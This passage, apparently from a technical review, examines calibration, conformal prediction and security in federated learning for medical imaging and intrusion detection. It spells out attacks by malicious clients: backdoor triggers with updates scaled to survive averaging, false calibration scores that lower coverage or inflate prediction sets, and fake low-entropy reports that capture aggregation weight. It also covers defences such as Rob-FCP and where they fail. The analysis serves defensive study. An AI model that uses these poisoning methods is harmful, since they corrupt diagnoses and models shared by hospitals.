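CalFAT improved accuracy on unaltered images by 10 to 26 points, but under AutoAttack it gained less than one point on every dataset.

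Other work also points to skew as a problem. In *RobQFL* (2025), which studies federated learning with quantum models, adversarial training stopped helping or even did harm when the clients' labels were skewed. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) gives every client part of a shared dataset in which all classes are equally common, but hospitals may not be allowed to share data this way.

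As with FedLC, the "calibrated" in CalFAT's full name refers to the adjusted logits, and Chen, Liu and colleagues report only accuracy in their main comparison. A client would have to add the logarithms of its own class frequencies back to the logits to get local probabilities.

A brief search found no studies that measure the confidence or entropy of federated models on adversarial inputs. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* describes defences against evasion mainly in terms of accuracy. *Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning* (2025) notes that earlier work on federated learning had not treated uncertainty as a target, though the attack it presents comes from a participant in training.

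The unreported calibration error on adversarial inputs could be large. CalFAT's CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 65% of unaltered images and 23% of images altered by AutoAttack. If its average confidence were 0.65 on both, it would be overconfident by 42 percentage points on the altered images. Clients could measure this error by altering their own test cases and sending the server the same statistics they send for ordinary F-ECE.

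## Why reliable uncertainty is not security

An altered photograph can make a model both wrong and overconfident, so reliable uncertainty and security can look like the same property. They make different demands, however. Reliability is an average over a population. If P is the population and t the largest acceptable error, a model is reliable when

calibration error over P ≤ t

Security concerns the worst that a stated kind of attacker can do. A system is secure against that kind of attacker when

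harm caused by a ≤ t, for every action a open to the attacker

Suppose a model misclassifies one photograph in 10,000 with high confidence because of a rare pattern of reflections. These errors hardly affect its average calibration. But an attacker who discovers the pattern can add it to any photograph, and the model will be wrong every time.

The two properties also need different tests. A hospital can estimate calibration from held-out cases, and more cases make the estimate more precise. No number of ordinary cases can establish security, because attackers don't pick their inputs at random from P, so testers have to study the defence and try to break it.

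The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two as well. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as different characteristics of trustworthy AI. A diagram in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* puts "valid and reliable" at the base of the other characteristics, as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. According to a law firm's summary, Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework*, a secure system in NIST's sense maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability. In federated learning, attackers can threaten all three:

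- **Integrity:** a malicious client sends poisoned updates that make the global model give wrong answers, either generally or only when an input contains a hidden trigger.
- **Availability:** a malicious client sends updates or statistics that make the model useless to everyone.
- **Confidentiality:** somebody works out from the updates or the finished model what a client's private data contain.

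### A compromised model can pass a calibration test

A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is a mark that makes the model give an answer chosen by the attacker. For example, a malicious client could add a small blue dot to some of its melanoma photographs, label them "mole" and train on them. If ten equally large clients take part, averaging divides the client's change to the weights by ten, so the client can multiply that change by ten before sending it. If the attack succeeds, the global model classifies ordinary photographs as before but outputs "mole, 0.99" for any melanoma with a blue dot.

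Such a trigger can have only a small effect on ECE. Assume that the compromised model behaves exactly like a clean one on photographs without the dot, and that the bin edges are fixed. Before the division by n, the number of test cases, each case contributes between −1 and 1 to its bin's difference between total confidence and correct predictions. When the trigger changes the prediction for a case, the old contribution leaves one bin and a new one enters the same bin or another. Each of these two steps changes the sum of absolute differences by at most 1. If a fraction q of the test cases contain the trigger, then

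| ECE of compromised model − ECE of clean model | ≤ 2qn / n = 2q

With 100 triggered cases among 10,000, ECE changes by at most 0.02, and usually by less. If the clean model is well calibrated and the trigger makes it misclassify 100 melanomas with confidence 0.99, ECE rises by about 0.01. That rise is easy to miss in a federation where honest training produces an ECE of 0.05 or more.

ECE can even improve. Suppose the top bin holds 5,000 other cases with a confidence of 0.97, and the model is right about 99% of them. The model is underconfident by 100 cases, which adds 0.01 to ECE. If the 100 triggered melanomas join this bin with the same confidence, their overconfidence adds up to 97 cases and cancels almost all the underconfidence, so the bin's contribution falls to 0.0003.

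In practice the test set will probably contain no blue dots, because only the attacker knows about them. ECE, accuracy, log-likelihood and coverage then stay exactly the same.

Conversely, a model can be badly calibrated without any attacker. *ChainLearn* (Sharma, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) divided chest X-rays among simulated hospitals with strong label skew. FedAvg had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.09 for central training. Every hospital was honest, so better security would not have reduced the calibration error.

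### False calibration scores

Reliability does depend on security when the server computes its uncertainty estimates from numbers that clients send. One example is the threshold in federated conformal prediction, which is set so that about 90% of the clients' calibration scores are at or below it.

Suppose malicious clients hold a share m of the calibration cases and report a score of zero for all of them. These zeros count towards the 90%, so the threshold has to cover only 0.9 − m of the cases out of the 1 − m that honest clients hold. Coverage on honest clients' cases falls to

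(0.9 − m) / (1 − m)

Coverage is 83% for m = 0.4 and 89% for m = 0.1. The attackers can't push coverage any lower with false scores alone, because zero is the lowest possible score. Reporting the highest possible score does more damage, because as soon as m exceeds 0.1, the threshold rises to the maximum and every prediction set contains every class.

Kang and colleagues tested both attacks with 40% malicious clients, and their results fit this calculation. The table also shows the results with their defence, Rob-FCP. The Sleep Heart Health Study (SHHS) data are recordings from sleeping patients, and PathMNIST contains images of tissue.

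| Dataset | Coverage under zero scores, no defence | Coverage under zero scores, Rob-FCP | Set size under maximum scores, no defence | Set size under maximum scores, Rob-FCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (10 classes) | 80.5% | 89.9% | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 82.9% | 89.7% | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 82.5% | 90.3% | 200.0 | 43.7 |
| SHHS (6) | 83.5% | 90.1% | 6.0 | 1.4 |
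| PathMNIST (9) | 83.7% | 90.0% | 9.0 | 1.3 |

(Kang and colleagues describe the attacks with the scale reversed, so that a high score means the model did well. They call the attack that lowers coverage the "coverage attack", a name that later papers give to the attack that enlarges the sets.)

Rob-FCP looks for clients whose scores are distributed differently from everyone else's:

1. Each client sends a histogram with the share of its scores in each bin.
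2. The server computes the distance between every pair of histograms.
3. If K_b clients are honest, each client's "maliciousness score" is its average distance to its K_b − 1 nearest neighbours.
4. The server keeps the K_b clients with the lowest maliciousness scores and computes the threshold from their histograms.

Suppose three honest clients have the two-bin histograms (0.80, 0.20), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.70, 0.30), and two malicious clients both have (1, 0). Each client's maliciousness score is its average distance to its two nearest neighbours, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between histograms. Each malicious client is at distance 0 from the other and 0.4 from the nearest honest client, so both score 0.20. The honest clients score 0.10 to 0.15, so the server removes the two malicious ones. The method requires an honest majority so that malicious clients are too few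 to supply all of one another's neighbours.

The filter can fail if honest clients differ too much. Suppose the third honest client is a hospital with difficult patients and a histogram of (0.40, 0.60). The honest clients' maliciousness scores become 0.25, 0.30 and 0.75. The malicious clients still score 0.20, so the server keeps both and removes two honest clients.

Kang and colleagues argue that such large differences are unlikely once a model is well trained. In their experiments, coverage stayed between 88.7% and 91.3% at five levels of label skew on four datasets. They add that a malicious client imitating honest ones can escape the filter but then has little effect on the threshold. Random noise was harder to filter out than constant false scores. When malicious clients added noise to their scores, Rob-FCP's coverage was 92% to 93% on four of the five datasets.

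The server may not know how many clients are malicious. Kang and colleagues estimate the number by trying every possible value of K_b. For each value, they fit a normal distribution to the histograms of the K_b least suspicious clients. They then choose the value for which those clients fit well and the others fit badly.

They also prove that coverage stays within a certain distance of the target if malicious clients are in the minority. One part of that distance depends on how much honest clients differ:

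N_m · σ / (n_b · (1 − τ))

Here N_m is the malicious clients' total number of cases, n_b is the number of cases at the smallest honest client, τ is the ratio of malicious to honest clients, and σ is the largest difference between two honest clients' expected histograms. For six honest and four malicious clients of equal size, the formula gives 12σ, so even a σ of 0.01 weakens the guarantee by 12 percentage points. Kang and colleagues write that coverage approaches the target as the honest clients get more cases, but this term doesn't shrink if the malicious clients' datasets grow at the same rate. Another term, for random variation in the histograms, exceeds 1 when these ten clients have 1,000 cases each and the histograms have ten bins. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at that size, and the experiments are better evidence for Rob-FCP than the guarantee is.

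### Protecting training as well

Rob-FCP assumes that training was secure. If malicious clients poison the training too, coverage can stay at 90%, but the predictions become less precise. Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, try to limit this damage. In each round, a client exchanges only M randomly chosen parameters, out of the model's D, with the server. If a malicious client adds independent noise with variance s² to each parameter, the expected squared size of the noise that reaches the server is M·s² instead of D·s². Sharing 15 of 50 parameters reduces it by 70%.

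The simulation had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, that jointly learned to predict a number. The malicious clients added noise during training and sent false scores during calibration. Each prediction is an interval for that number, so narrower is better.

| Method | Coverage, low false scores | Width, low false scores | Coverage, high false scores | Width, high false scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
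| No defence | 87.5% | 1.88 | 100.0% | 7.77 |
| Rob-FCP | 90.1% | 2.04 | 90.1% | 2.04 |
| Filtering and partial sharing | 90.0% | 1.76 | 90.0% | 1.76 |

The undefended coverage of 87.5% is exactly what the formula gives for m = 0.2. Partial sharing made the intervals 14% narrower than Rob-FCP's, and the difference was similar on real superconductor data. The conference version, *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026), reports intervals 1.8 times narrower than Rob-FCP's under somewhat different settings, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

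Partial sharing is a weak defence against an attacker who adapts. The attacker can restore the noise's original expected size at the server by multiplying its variance by D/M, which is 3.3 in this example. Lari and colleagues also assume that the noise doesn't depend on which parameters a client shares, and they leave attackers who exploit that information to future work. They report coverage close to 90% under more deliberate attacks on training, such as reversing the direction of updates. But coverage is a poor test of whether training was secure, because a badly poisoned model can also reach 90% if its intervals are wide enough.

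### Giving more weight to confident clients

Some methods let the clients' reported uncertainty decide how much influence each client has. *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* (2026) trains a model to recognise a type of movement in videos of babies. It replaces FedAvg's weights with weights proportional to

n_i / (H_i + ε)

where n_i is client i's number of training examples, H_i is its model's average predictive entropy on its own validation cases, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With three clients, this changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.0 percentage points compared with FedAvg, depending on how the data were divided.

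Low entropy is a doubtful sign of quality even when every client is honest. In the same experiments, models that clients trained separately had slightly lower average entropy than the federated models, but their accuracy was 77% to 79%, compared with 85% to 86% for the federated models. The paper acknowledges that a model with low entropy may be overconfident and wrong. Label skew makes this more likely. A village practice that has recorded only moles can train a model that always predicts "mole" with almost no entropy, and the formula would give that model a very large weight.

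A dishonest client can exploit the formula. If three equally large clients all have an entropy of 0.09, each has a third of the weight. If one of them reports 0.001 instead, its share rises to 98% and it practically controls the global model. The paper also tests a variant that divides n_i by 1 + 0.25 × (validation loss + entropy), which is much safer. If loss and entropy add up to 0.5 at the two honest clients and the third reports zero for both, its share rises only from 33% to 36%. The paper tests neither version against an attacker.

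Sharma and colleagues combine the predictions of hospitals that use different networks. A program on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, gives each hospital the weight

capacity × confidence × (1 − ECE) + participation bonus

up to a maximum of 1.5. Capacity is 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, depending on the hospital's hardware. The hospitals report their own average confidence and ECE. Among three hospitals with a capacity of 1.0, a confidence of 0.80, an ECE of 0.10 and no bonus, one that falsely reports perfect figures increases its share from 33% to 41%. The damage is limited because the formula has no small number in the denominator, but the program can't detect the lie. It checks a hospital's identity and the type of network it declares, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it can't verify the reported confidence or ECE. They tested an attacker who lied about hardware, but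 not one who lied about calibration.

The benefit of these weights is also unclear. They gave a lower ECE than equal weights in five of six settings, but mostly by small amounts. With only five repetitions, the statistical test that Sharma and colleagues used can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so none of the differences could be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

They suggest checking the reported figures on shared test cases or with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a hospital prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof would not show that the hospital's labels are genuine. Shared test cases avoid that problem, but they may not resemble any one hospital's patients.

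Ordinary calibration reports need the same caution, because a client that holds a tenth of the test cases can change the pooled ECE by up to 0.20, even if it sends only numbers that real predictions could have produced. This follows from the argument used for hidden triggers.

### A calibrated detector of attacks

In intrusion detection, people can easily confuse a security tool with a secure system. An intrusion detector monitors network traffic and classifies it as harmless or as a particular kind of attack. In *A Federated Calibration Framework for ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Talpini, Civiero and colleagues trained a detector on traffic from connected devices, divided among ten simulated clients. The classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, was clearly miscalibrated at every level of label skew, although no client was malicious.

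Talpini and colleagues corrected it with Platt scaling, which replaces the score f for each class with

1 / (1 + exp(−(a·f + b)))

and then rescales the results to add up to one. The clients fit a and b on their own data, and the server averages them as in FedAvg. Calibration was almost as good as when the server fitted a and b on pooled data, and better than when each client fitted its own. It hardly mattered whether the clients used 50 or 1,000 examples per class. Rare attacks such as ransomware remained poorly calibrated, however. One reason may be that the clients balanced the classes in their calibration data, which makes rare attacks look more common than they are.

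A network administrator can use these probabilities to decide which alarms to investigate first. They don't show whether somebody has tampered with the detector, and an attacker can also tamper with the correction. If nine of ten equally large clients send a = 1 for every class and the tenth sends a = −9, the average is zero. The corrected probabilities then no longer depend on the traffic, so ransomware and harmless traffic get the same probabilities. Limiting the values the server accepts, or taking the median instead of the average, would prevent this particular attack.

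### Different tests and different remedies

Anyone who deploys a federated model needs both reliable uncertainty and security. A hospital that finds a problem has to know whether it concerns uncertainty or security, because the tests and remedies differ.

| Problem | How to test for it | What can help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong confidence on familiar cases | Compare confidence with results on each client's held-out cases | Recalibration |
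| False calibration statistics | Simulate malicious clients that know how the filter works | Filtering, limits on accepted values |
| Hidden triggers | Try to plant triggers, and search the finished model for them | Limits on the size of updates, robust averaging |
| Leakage of private data | Try to recover data from the updates and the model | Secure aggregation, differential privacy |

Recalibration does little against a hidden trigger. In a two-class model, a temperature of 2 changes the prediction for the melanoma with the blue dot from "mole, 0.99" to "mole, 0.91". The diagnosis is still wrong, and 0.91 is probably high enough for the doctor to skip a review. Similarly, removing every malicious client does not correct the miscalibration caused by label skew.

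Some remedies also conflict. Rob-FCP needs each client's histogram, which secure aggregation would hide. Lari and colleagues note that histograms reveal less than individual scores but offer no formal privacy guarantee, and that adding noise for differential privacy would add a trade-off with robustness and accuracy. A filter can also remove an honest hospital because its patients are unusual. The threshold then reflects only the other hospitals' easier cases, so the excluded hospital's prediction sets will omit the right diagnosis too often. A federation that adds such a filter should measure coverage again at every client, including those the filter removed.
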